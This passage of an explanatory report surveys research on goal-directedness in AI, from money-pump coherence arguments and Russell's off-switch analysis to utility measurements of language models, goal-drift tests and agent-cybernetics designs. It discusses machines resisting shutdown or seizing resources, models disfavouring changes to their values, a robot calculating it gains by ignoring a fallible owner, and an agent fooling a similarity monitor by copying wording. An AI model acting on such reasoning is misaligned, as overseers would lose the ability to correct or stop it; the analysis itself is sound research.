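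| A for B, plus one unit | It prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent is back where it started but three units poorer, and the trader can begin again. Such an agent can lose resources even without a trader. Omohundro's example was somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and fuel driving between them. He thought competition and natural selection would remove such weaknesses only where a rival was already exploiting them, whereas a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of them in advance.

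Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave the argument its best-known form. In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he claimed that the money pump was one example of a large family of "coherence theorems". Each theorem, he wrote, shows that an agent that isn't defeating itself in a particular way must look consistent in a corresponding way.

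One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a machine that saves one life and turns down a $1 million programme that would save four. Moving the money would save three more people. If no such improvement is available, then, leaving aside projects too big for the budget, one can describe the administrator as putting a single price on a life and funding only the projects that cost no more than that per life saved. Yudkowsky pointed out that the administrator need not have this price in mind. It describes the choices, like the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

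In another example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. Yudkowsky concluded that she had wasted three apples. A reader replied that Alice may dislike fruit. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, then her successive holdings are worth −23, −21, −18 and −17, and every trade was an improvement. Yudkowsky had assumed that Alice wants more fruit, so the reply doesn't refute him, but it shows that nobody can call a series of trades wasteful without knowing something about what the trader wants.

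### From consistency to danger

An agent could pass every test of this kind and spend its life knitting. To get from consistency to a machine that seizes resources and resists shutdown, one has to add several premises:

- The machine satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and doesn't merely avoid going round in circles.
- Its utility depends on how the world turns out, and not just on which actions it performs.
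- Resources and running time would help it get what it values, and it doesn't value people's welfare enough to hold back.
- It understands its situation well enough to see this, and is able to act on it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the step to the second premise in 2018. According to Ronny Fernandez's summary in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. One such function assigns 1 to each action the system would in fact take after a given history, and 0 to every other action. A robot that twitches at random maximises this function. Kreindler and Jameson's cost for the ship's controller, which is zero whenever the helmsman follows the rule, works in the same way. Even the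 victim of the money pump maximises utility if it most values trading in a circle.

Fernandez thought Shah's argument technically sound, but held that Shah had missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker conclusion than the one Shah had attacked. She held that the arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directedness, even if they don't prove that an advanced machine must have it. By "goal-directed" she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She also explained that the dispute is about more than the meaning of the word. A concept of goal-directedness that fits every possible creature can't imply danger, because some possible creatures are harmless.

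A more concrete defence starts from how developers train AI systems. They usually score a system by its results. A preference for circular trades may be logically possible, but it would earn a low score and training would soon remove it. This is a good reason to expect machines that pursue outcomes, and Shah accepted that there were reasons of this sort. But these reasons depend on facts about developers and training methods, which have to be checked for each method and can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

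John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, offered another defence when he reviewed Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that the result is trivial if anything can count as a resource. But he argued that agents with a large effect on the world will need things like energy and money for almost any purpose, so we can infer what they want from how they trade those things off. This gives the theory some content. It also reverses Omohundro's argument, which went from utility maximisation to the pursuit of resources. Using both arguments together is therefore circular unless there is independent evidence that the agent maximises utility or that it pursues resources.

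### The egg and the wedding album

The premise about the axioms had received less attention. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI had cited and concluded that none of them shows what those writers claimed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, connects axioms with a way of representing preferences and does not involve losing resources. The "Dutch book" arguments that descend from Ramsey's cunning bettor do involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had mentioned, also deals with strategies that some other strategy beats, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

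Completeness is the important assumption that can fail. Like the parent choosing between two jobs, an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference, and no single utility function can represent such preferences.

This agent can be money-pumped too. It starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. It prefers neither side in either swap, so it might accept both and end up a dollar worse off. But it could also refuse either trade without going against any preference, unlike the agent with circular preferences, which wanted every trade in the table. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down. An agent that follows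 it will keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. He proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

The drawback of this policy is that the agent has to remember what it refused. If it is offered the album or the plain egg, its choice may depend on how it came by the album. The policy also matters in practice for the chess robot, because a machine with a preferential gap between continuing to run and shutting down might have no reason to use any resources to stay plugged in.

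Shah replied that at least one coherence theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between situations, and no series of moves that ends where it began loses the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to go from C back to A, since otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move assumes that its preferences are complete. Thornley agreed that the result was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. By the end, they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

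Another philosopher, Adam Bales, asked whether it would matter to an advanced AI that somebody *could* exploit it. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite strong commercial pressure, and voting can make a board's preferences circular. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards go on voting anyway, presumably because rivals seldom find a way to profit from the circle, or because voting has other advantages. Fraudsters mostly take people's money by lying, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against that. A developer might do better to work on making a system harder to deceive than on making its preferences consistent.

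Bales also noted that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. This seems odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. He concluded that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often. To predict anything from this, one still has to say what kind of utility function the system is likely to have.

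So the coherence arguments show much less than Omohundro claimed in 2008. This doesn't affect the chess robot example. A machine that plans ahead to win as many games as possible, and that understands what a plug is, would have a reason to protect the plug that doesn't depend on any theorem about money pumps.

### Machines that don't know what we want

In 2019 Stuart Russell took the title of his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" from Norbert Wiener. In his book *Human Compatible*, published the same year, he proposed changing the standard model of AI that he had helped to teach, in which machines optimise objectives that people give them. He objected, and repeated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that we can hardly ever write down our objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess. For example, an algorithm that selects social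 media posts to maximise clicks may learn to make its users more predictable instead of showing them what they like.

In Russell's alternative, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and has to learn about them from what people do. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But the robot can instead announce the plan and leave the off switch within the owner's reach. If she knows which case it is, she will let a good plan continue and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot protects the switch because her decision whether to use it gives the robot information about her preferences.

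This works only while the robot has something to learn. If it is sure that the plan is good, it learns nothing from the owner's decision and gains nothing by waiting. Waiting can even leave it worse off if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of the plan, so going ahead is worth 7, and the owner makes the wrong decision one time in five, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the robot does slightly better by ignoring her.

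Russell's robot is still an expected-utility maximiser, and he states the problem and the remedy in decision-theoretic terms. But the remedy restores the part of Wiener's sentence that people had stopped quoting. Russell says the main difference from the standard model is that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. The owner of the bottle factory lacked information flowing the other way, from the machine to the person. Both flows are needed, because the robot's owner can't judge a plan that she doesn't understand or hears about too late.

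### Asking language models what they prefer

Omohundro and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that didn't exist. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of existing language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B".

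Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 79% of the time. A good fit across many pairs means that one set of numbers describes most of the model's choices.

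The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models' preferences were circular for fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

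Shah's objection doesn't make these results trivial, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, and a model that answered at random would not have ranked them consistently. But a consistent ranking of sentences is not a plan to bring about the outcomes they describe. In the free answers, even the largest models may have chosen something other than their top-ranked option in more than a third of cases.

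Mazeika and colleagues' most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which they calculated by fitting curves to its choices between different numbers of people. They also noted that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. It is hard to say which answer shows what the model values. The forced choice had no option for valuing the lives equally, and converting answers of "A" or "B" into exchange rates can turn small leanings into large ratios. The curves are logarithmic, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If two countries' curves have different slopes, the exchange rate between them therefore changes with the number of people.

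The method also can't detect Thornley's preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" appears to choose each outcome half the time, as does one that finds them equally good. A model with a preferential gap between the egg and the album might look the same. They could distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to the egg and asking again.

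Some of Mazeika and colleagues' findings bear on Omohundro's predictions. Larger models gave lower utility to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed, and the stronger the preference, the lower the utility. This resembles his claim that a maximiser will protect its utility function. But larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which a machine indifferent to everyone else would not be. Mazeika and colleagues said the results do not show that current models resist changes to their values. The models they tested were current in early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones that act for long periods on their own. A study of what such agents do when somebody tries to stop them would be better evidence than their answers to a questionnaire.

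## How to tell from outside what a system is aiming at

One way to find out what a system is aiming at is to obstruct it. William Powers, a control engineer, turned this into an experimental method for psychology. According to The Psychologist, he had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War.

Powers's perceptual control theory begins with a complaint about a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The arrow marked "input", which enters the control loop from the left, is the reference signal, like the setting on a thermostat's dial, but psychologists took it for a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. What the system senses enters along the feedback path. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that the diagram, read correctly, shows that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. An observer has no direct access to the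 reference signal in people and animals, but Powers thought that its setting could be worked out by experiment, and that "purpose" was another name for that setting.

### Opening a window and warming the sensor

The experiment starts with a guess about which variable the system controls. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as expected, the guess is wrong. If it hardly moves, something is probably cancelling the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter blocks the system's ability to sense the variable, which should stop the system from controlling it.

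A thermostat is set to 20 °C, and somebody opens a window. This would cool the room by 6 degrees if the furnace went on burning as before, but the room cools by only half a degree because the furnace burns more. So far, the thermostat seems to control the temperature of the room. Then somebody puts a lamp beside the thermometer, which makes it read 4 degrees too high. The reading jumps to 24, the furnace goes out, and the room cools to 16, at which point the thermometer reads 20 again.

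| Guess | Disturbance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per hour | Open window | Rises sharply | Wrong |
| Room temperature | Open window | Falls 0.5 degrees instead of 6 | Possible |
| Room temperature | Lamp by the thermometer | Falls to 16 and stays there | Wrong |
| Thermometer reading | Lamp by the thermometer | Returns to 20 | Possible |

The thermostat controls its sensor's reading, but an observer can't ordinarily tell this because the reading matches the room's temperature. Powers pointed out that designers have to protect a sensor from everything except what the user cares about, which makes the device appear to control its effects on the world. A decoy that draws a torpedo away from a ship separates what the device senses from what its user cares about, as a lamp near the thermostat would. The decoy also answers part of Taylor's complaint about interpretation,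 since an experimenter can use it to find out that the torpedo steers by noise without asking the navy.

Powers tried the method on people. A volunteer held a handle that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a slowly changing random push that the volunteer could not see or feel. Practised volunteers who tried to hold the bar level with a row of dots kept it there to within about 2% of its full range. The handle's movements mirrored the hidden push, with a correlation usually above 0.99, but their correlation with the bar's movements was usually below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would have dismissed the bar as irrelevant, though it was the volunteer's only source of information about the push.

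A harder version had four bars, each with its own random push. The handle moved the first and third one way and the second and fourth the other way, and the volunteer secretly chose one to hold still. The handle always moved all four bars, so its movements alone didn't reveal the choice. Powers calculated a stability factor that compares how much each bar would be expected to wander with how much it did. The factor is zero if the two agree and negative if something is steadying the bar. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the bar the volunteer was controlling, and close to zero for the others on long runs. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

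He also warned about a mistake that he called the behavioural illusion. Suppose a house needs one unit of heat an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. With the thermostat at 20, the furnace supplies 20 units when it is freezing outside and 10 units when it is 10 °C. Plotted on a graph, the readings make a perfect straight line, and it is tempting to call this a law of the thermostat's behaviour. But the slope belongs to the walls. Any other controller that held the room at 20 would give the same line, and better insulation would flatten it without anybody touching the thermostat. (Reading a cost function off a ship's controller runs into the same difficulty if one is wrong about the ship.)

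*Tutorial PCT*, an introduction to the theory, stresses that if there is no control, the test will show that there isn't. The test can rule out any one guess this way, but ruling out control of everything is much harder, because somebody has to think of the right variable first. Once Powers's volunteers realised they could also keep two bars level with each other, or three in a straight line, he counted 16 things they might be holding constant on a screen with only four bars. Outside the laboratory the list of possible variables is endless, and there are some disturbances an experimenter could not apply. IAPCT (2022) gives the example of somebody trying to get married despite disapproving parents and competing suitors.

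The test comes entirely from the feedback tradition. It can identify the variable a system controls and its set point, but it doesn't rank outcomes, so it can't show whether a room at 18 degrees is as bad as one at 22, or how much fuel is worth burning to avoid either.

### A ball, a thermostat and a tree

Powers began with a system and asked what it controls, whereas Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, began with everything in the scene, before singling out a system. In his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, he defines an *optimising system* as a part of the world that moves from a wide range of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

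One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The table applies Flint's definition to three other cases. The thermostat column is this report's own application, since Flint mentions heat regulators only in passing.

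| | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat, furnace and house | Tree and its plot of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | Anywhere in the bowl | Any temperature the furnace can correct | Any living tree, or a seed |
| Target | The bottom | About 20 °C | A tree of full size |
| Recovers from | A nudge | An open window | The loss of a branch, or even the trunk |
| Doesn't recover from | Becoming a cube | Crossed wires | Dead roots |
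| Part that does the optimising | None | Thermostat and furnace | None |
| How to change the target | Reshape the bowl | Turn the dial | Alter the DNA in every cell |

All three qualify. Billiard balls don't, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it also fails to qualify. The water starts in the bottle and a drop outside never gets back in, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

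Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition of purpose included the compass needle, which made it hard to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and counts the marble as a weak case. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the marble to the bottom makes a stronger case, because the two together can also cope with a barrier halfway down, which gravity alone can't. The last two rows of the table separate the cases better than the first three do. The thermostat has an identifiable part that does the regulating, and a tiny change to that part gives the whole system a different target. Von Glasersfeld had identified the same feature when he observed that a compass has no setting.

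The definition requires a "small" target, but the observer has a lot of freedom in how to measure size. The definition gives no answer until the observer chooses a measure. On a scale of temperature, the range from 19 to 21 °C is a small part of the range from 5 to 35. But the molecules in a sealed room have more possible combinations of position and velocity when the room is warm than when it is cold, so by that count, heating a cold room takes it to a *larger* set of states. When Flint considers the universe, he counts arrangements of atoms, and he excludes its slide towards a uniform gas from the definition because nearly all possible arrangements are close to uniform.

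The essay draws much more on feedback than on utility. It defines a target as a set that each state is either in or out of, like the limits on Ashby's essential variables, and it uses no gambles or probabilities.

### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as one a plumber chose for the job, but the rock isn't trying to do anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tells the plumber from the rock by asking what would happen if the pipe were wider. The plumber would fetch a bigger rock, while the rock would stay as it is. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects.

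The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

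The experimenter now changes the set-up and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, the mouse should switch to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the other side three times in four, because trying to go left is then the best way to end up on the right. These switches show that the mouse chooses its direction *because of* where it leads.

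Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it only uses. Suppose a hatch delivers cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. Changes in the ice then stop affecting the mouse's choice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the cheese is instead cut off from everything that follows from it, the mouse still responds to changes in how its choice of direction affects the cheese it gets, so the cheese is an end in itself. Kenton and colleagues turned these comparisons into an algorithm that uses the experiments' results to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities, and proved that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions.

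The assumptions are demanding. Agents must choose the best policy after every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. Someone must also decide beforehand which variables describe events in a single trial and which describe rules that hold across trials.

If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a program trained by reward. The training process would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program, whose rules no longer change, generally wouldn't adapt. They conclude that simple agents often get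 much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, which is roughly what critics of the idea that a thermostat has a purpose had been saying since Warren.

Whenever Ashby reversed a connection in his homeostat, it found a new working setting. It therefore comes closer than a thermostat to passing the test, although it stops at the first stable arrangement it finds rather than searching for the best one.

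Training has fixed a language model's internal numbers, but the model can still respond to new text. If it is told that a button that used to open a door now locks it, it may well stop pressing the button. A finished model can therefore pass a test that changes what its actions do, when the change can be explained in a sentence, even if most trained programs can't.

Kenton and colleagues write that their definition can be read as an elaboration of the cybernetic one and is fully consistent with decision theory. It draws on both accounts, since the idea of disturbing a system to see whether it compensates comes from feedback, and the theorem assumes expected-utility maximisation. Later work has made the definition's origins even less clear. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it under the name "functional agency" and describes it as grounded in decision theory, but cites the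 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues for what functional agency has in common with human agency.

### Whether a goal predicts better than a rule

Sometimes we can't run experiments such as rewiring the heater or moving the cheese, and we have only a record of what the system did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Two groups have turned his proposal into a calculation.

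*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An *agent* description is a goal, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting", together with the assumption that the system usually does whatever serves the goal best. Orseau and colleagues give each kind a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to find how probable each is after watching the system.

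They tried this in a small grid where a triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the four possible goals are coloured balloons. A device's next move may depend on its last move and on what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations, and so 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across empty squares, straight towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. The formula for an agent gives this path a probability of about 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of red times 1/11 because nobody knows beforehand how reliably the agent pursues its goal. The formula for a device gives about 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87%. If all four balloons are behind the triangle, the same ten steps lead towards none of them, and the probability that it is a device rises above 99.9%.

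Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support talk of beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short to describe. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a much clearer case of an agent. It only reacts to the position on the board and need not look ahead, but the rule it follows is an enormous list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Agency in this sense therefore doesn't require planning.

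The comparison between agent and device descriptions depends on which descriptions one allows. A sufficiently general device could contain both the goal and a procedure for working out the best way to reach it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that procedure to the description, so further observation can't increase the agent description's advantage beyond that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising a device for the time its calculations take. Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

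In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. They start with a utility function and model how a system would behave if it achieved a given level of utility but otherwise acted as randomly as possible. They do this for every level, pick the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measure how much better that prediction is than a blind guess. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness* because the method maximises randomness, or entropy.

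A mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance that it will do so. This prediction's average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving left and right a 50% chance each scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always ran to the cheese and zero if it ran at random.

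Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since utilities have no natural unit. MacDermott and colleagues rejected a simpler method that would make the perfect mouse look more goal-directed if its cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Strangely, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure was an accident.

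The score leaves out predictable behaviour that the goal doesn't explain, such as that of a thermostat that turns a furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. The goal of keeping the squared distance from 20 °C small predicts what the furnace will do at 19 and 21. It gives no prediction at 20, where heating and cooling are equally good, although the thermostat always keeps doing what it did before. Because the room spends half its time at 20, the thermostat scores about 0.35 per step, half the maximum. The rule "on at 19, off at 21, otherwise no change" predicts every step.

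The marble scores higher than the thermostat. If one treats "left or right" as the marble's decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, it behaves just like the perfect mouse and scores 0.69. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude it, because a marble doesn't change direction when the consequences of rolling change. An observer who may choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour can give every predictable system the maximum score by choosing one that rewards exactly what the system did, as in Shah's objection about the twitching robot.

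Both of these predictive methods use utility theory and need no feedback loop. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and similar problems in attempts to find goals inside a model. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes that researchers study how it emerges in simulations. That conclusion seems too strong. The score depends on which variable one calls a decision and which utilities one allows, but two people who agree on those will both get 0.19 for the mouse. They still have to make those choices, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a score to settle whether an AI system is dangerous.

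### Language models under pressure

In most tests on language models, the experimenter supplies a goal in the instructions and checks whether the model pursues it, so there is no need to work out which goal to look for.

A model that fails a task may lack the ability or may not be fully using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by first testing the model on parts of the task. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of blocks that it can measure only roughly. One can calculate how tall a tower it should manage from how well it measures and stacks when tested on those skills alone. If, for illustration, it should reach 90 centimetres, random choices would give 50, and it builds one of 70, then it has used half of its ability. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of what they could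 do. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference.

This is a utility measure, since it compares a result with the best the model could have got. *Goal drift* is closer to what Powers studied. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal at the start of a simulated share-trading job, then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the record as it got longer. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the method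 is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

An agent that has drifted from its original goal may have acquired a new one or stopped correcting its course, just as a room can get cold because somebody turned down the thermostat or because the furnace is failing. Measuring how far the agent has drifted doesn't distinguish these cases, but Powers's test might. Suppose an agent instructed to hold shares in clean companies has ended up with a lot of oil shares, and the experimenter sells half of them. If the agent buys them back, and does so again after the next sale, it is defending the new position. If it leaves its holdings alone, it probably never had a new goal, and reminding it of the old one may be enough.

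### Are these agents cybernetic systems?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that engineers build language-model agents by trial and error, and that cybernetics can supply the missing science. Their "agent cybernetics" pairs each of six classical ideas, including feedback, requisite variety and homeostasis, with a design principle. They treat goal drift, for instance, as a failure of homeostasis. As tool results and error messages pile up, the original task makes up less and less of the model's input, and the agent turns to whatever makes the latest step look consistent.

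Wang and colleagues give some very specific advice. An agent that writes software should get a summary of its task again every 20 to 50 steps. After a failed test, the surrounding software should reject any edit that comes without a diagnosis, because models tend to repeat the same plan after receiving an error message. An agent may run a destructive command only if a person approves it, however confident the model is. This advice sounds sensible and, as they rightly say, could be tested, but they report no experiments. They don't measure drift with and without the reminders, and they give no figures to support their claim that monitoring an agent's own habits is the most valuable and cheapest improvement available.

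The proposal relies on Ashby's law, which requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment only when no two disturbances have the same remedy. Wang and colleagues write that complete control requires this much variety, but many of the ways a program can fail have the same remedy. Counting the states of the environment therefore doesn't give a minimum for the agent's variety.

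Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's ultrastable system in a way that affects safety. In the homeostat, repeated failure changed the connections but left the limits on the needles where Ashby had set them. In agent cybernetics, repeated failure can change the region that counts as success. An autopilot built on this principle might respond to a steep roll by reclassifying steep rolls as acceptable. Wang and colleagues see some of the danger, and want the agent to justify a revised goal with evidence or hand the problem to a person. But protecting the goal then depends on these safeguards, which are not part of Ashby's mechanism.

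Homeostasis also needs a sensor, and nobody has an instrument that measures an agent's faithfulness to its task the way a thermometer measures temperature. For research agents, Wang and colleagues propose to measure how similar each new search is to the original question and to raise an alarm when the similarity gets too low. An agent under pressure to keep the similarity high could copy the question's wording into every search while working on something else, just as a lamp beside a thermometer can keep the reading at 20 while the room is at 16.

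*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), which is also theoretical and reports no experiments, suggests that even a perfect sensor would not be enough. Ferreira grants that feedback explains how a system moves towards a target once the target is active, but it doesn't explain which of several targets should become active. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that notices three things at about the same time: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but if the messages were about an injured child on the way to hospital, they should come first and the warning could go to a colleague. Three well-built control loops, one for each concern, would all send alerts at once, and the assistant would need to know how much each concern matters to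 the user to put them in order.

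## Building artificial agents that keep variables within limits

Like Ferreira's personal assistant, an animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to decide what to do first. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) explain how animals could make this choice in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, and their account can also serve as a design for artificial agents.

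### Reward as a fall in need

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its theorists usually take the reward as given. Feedback theories of the body explain why low blood sugar should lead to eating, but not how an animal learns the long series of actions that gets it a meal. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two approaches by defining reward as a reduction in need.

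Let *hᵢ* be the level of a bodily variable and *hᵢ*\* its set point. The animal's *drive* is its distance from all its set points together:

*D* = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an action is the drive *D* before it minus the drive after it. If *n* and *m* are both 2, *D* is straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water then has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

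| Action | Food afterwards | Water afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat 3 units | On target | 4 short | 4 | 1 |
| Drink 4 units | 3 short | On target | 3 | 2 |
| Drink 8 units | 3 short | 4 over | 5 | 0 |
| Drink 10 units | 3 short | 6 over | 6.7 | −1.7 |

So the animal should drink first and stop at 4 units. The meal is worth only 1 here, though it would be worth 3 to an animal that wasn't thirsty. Real animals show this kind of interference too. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

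Keramati and Gutkin make *n* larger than *m*, so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal even when the animal lacks nothing else. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive of an animal that lacks only food is the square of the shortage. A unit of food is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal 4 units short, and 1 to an animal 1 unit short.

A problem with defining reward as the reduction in drive is that a detour that raises the drive doesn't lower an animal's total reward. Suppose one animal with a drive of 5 drinks at once and brings its drive to zero, for a reward of 5. Another starts with the same drive but wanders into the desert, where its drive rises to 9, stays there for a step, and then drinks. Its rewards are −4, 0 and 9, which also add up to 5, because drinking later reverses the increase in drive and earns back the lost reward.

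Discounting removes the refund. If a reward *t* steps away counts for only *γᵗ* of its value, with *γ* = 0.9, the first animal still gets 5 but the second gets −4 + 0.81 × 9 = 3.3. In general,

Σ *γᵗ*(*Dₜ* − *Dₜ₊₁*) = *D₀* − (1 − *γ*) Σ *γᵗDₜ₊₁*.

The starting drive *D₀* is fixed, so any behaviour that maximises the discounted rewards on the left also minimises the discounted deviations on the right. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence in continuous time. They suggest that it explains why animals discount the future at all, but that explanation depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. An animal that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would avoid the desert even without discounting.

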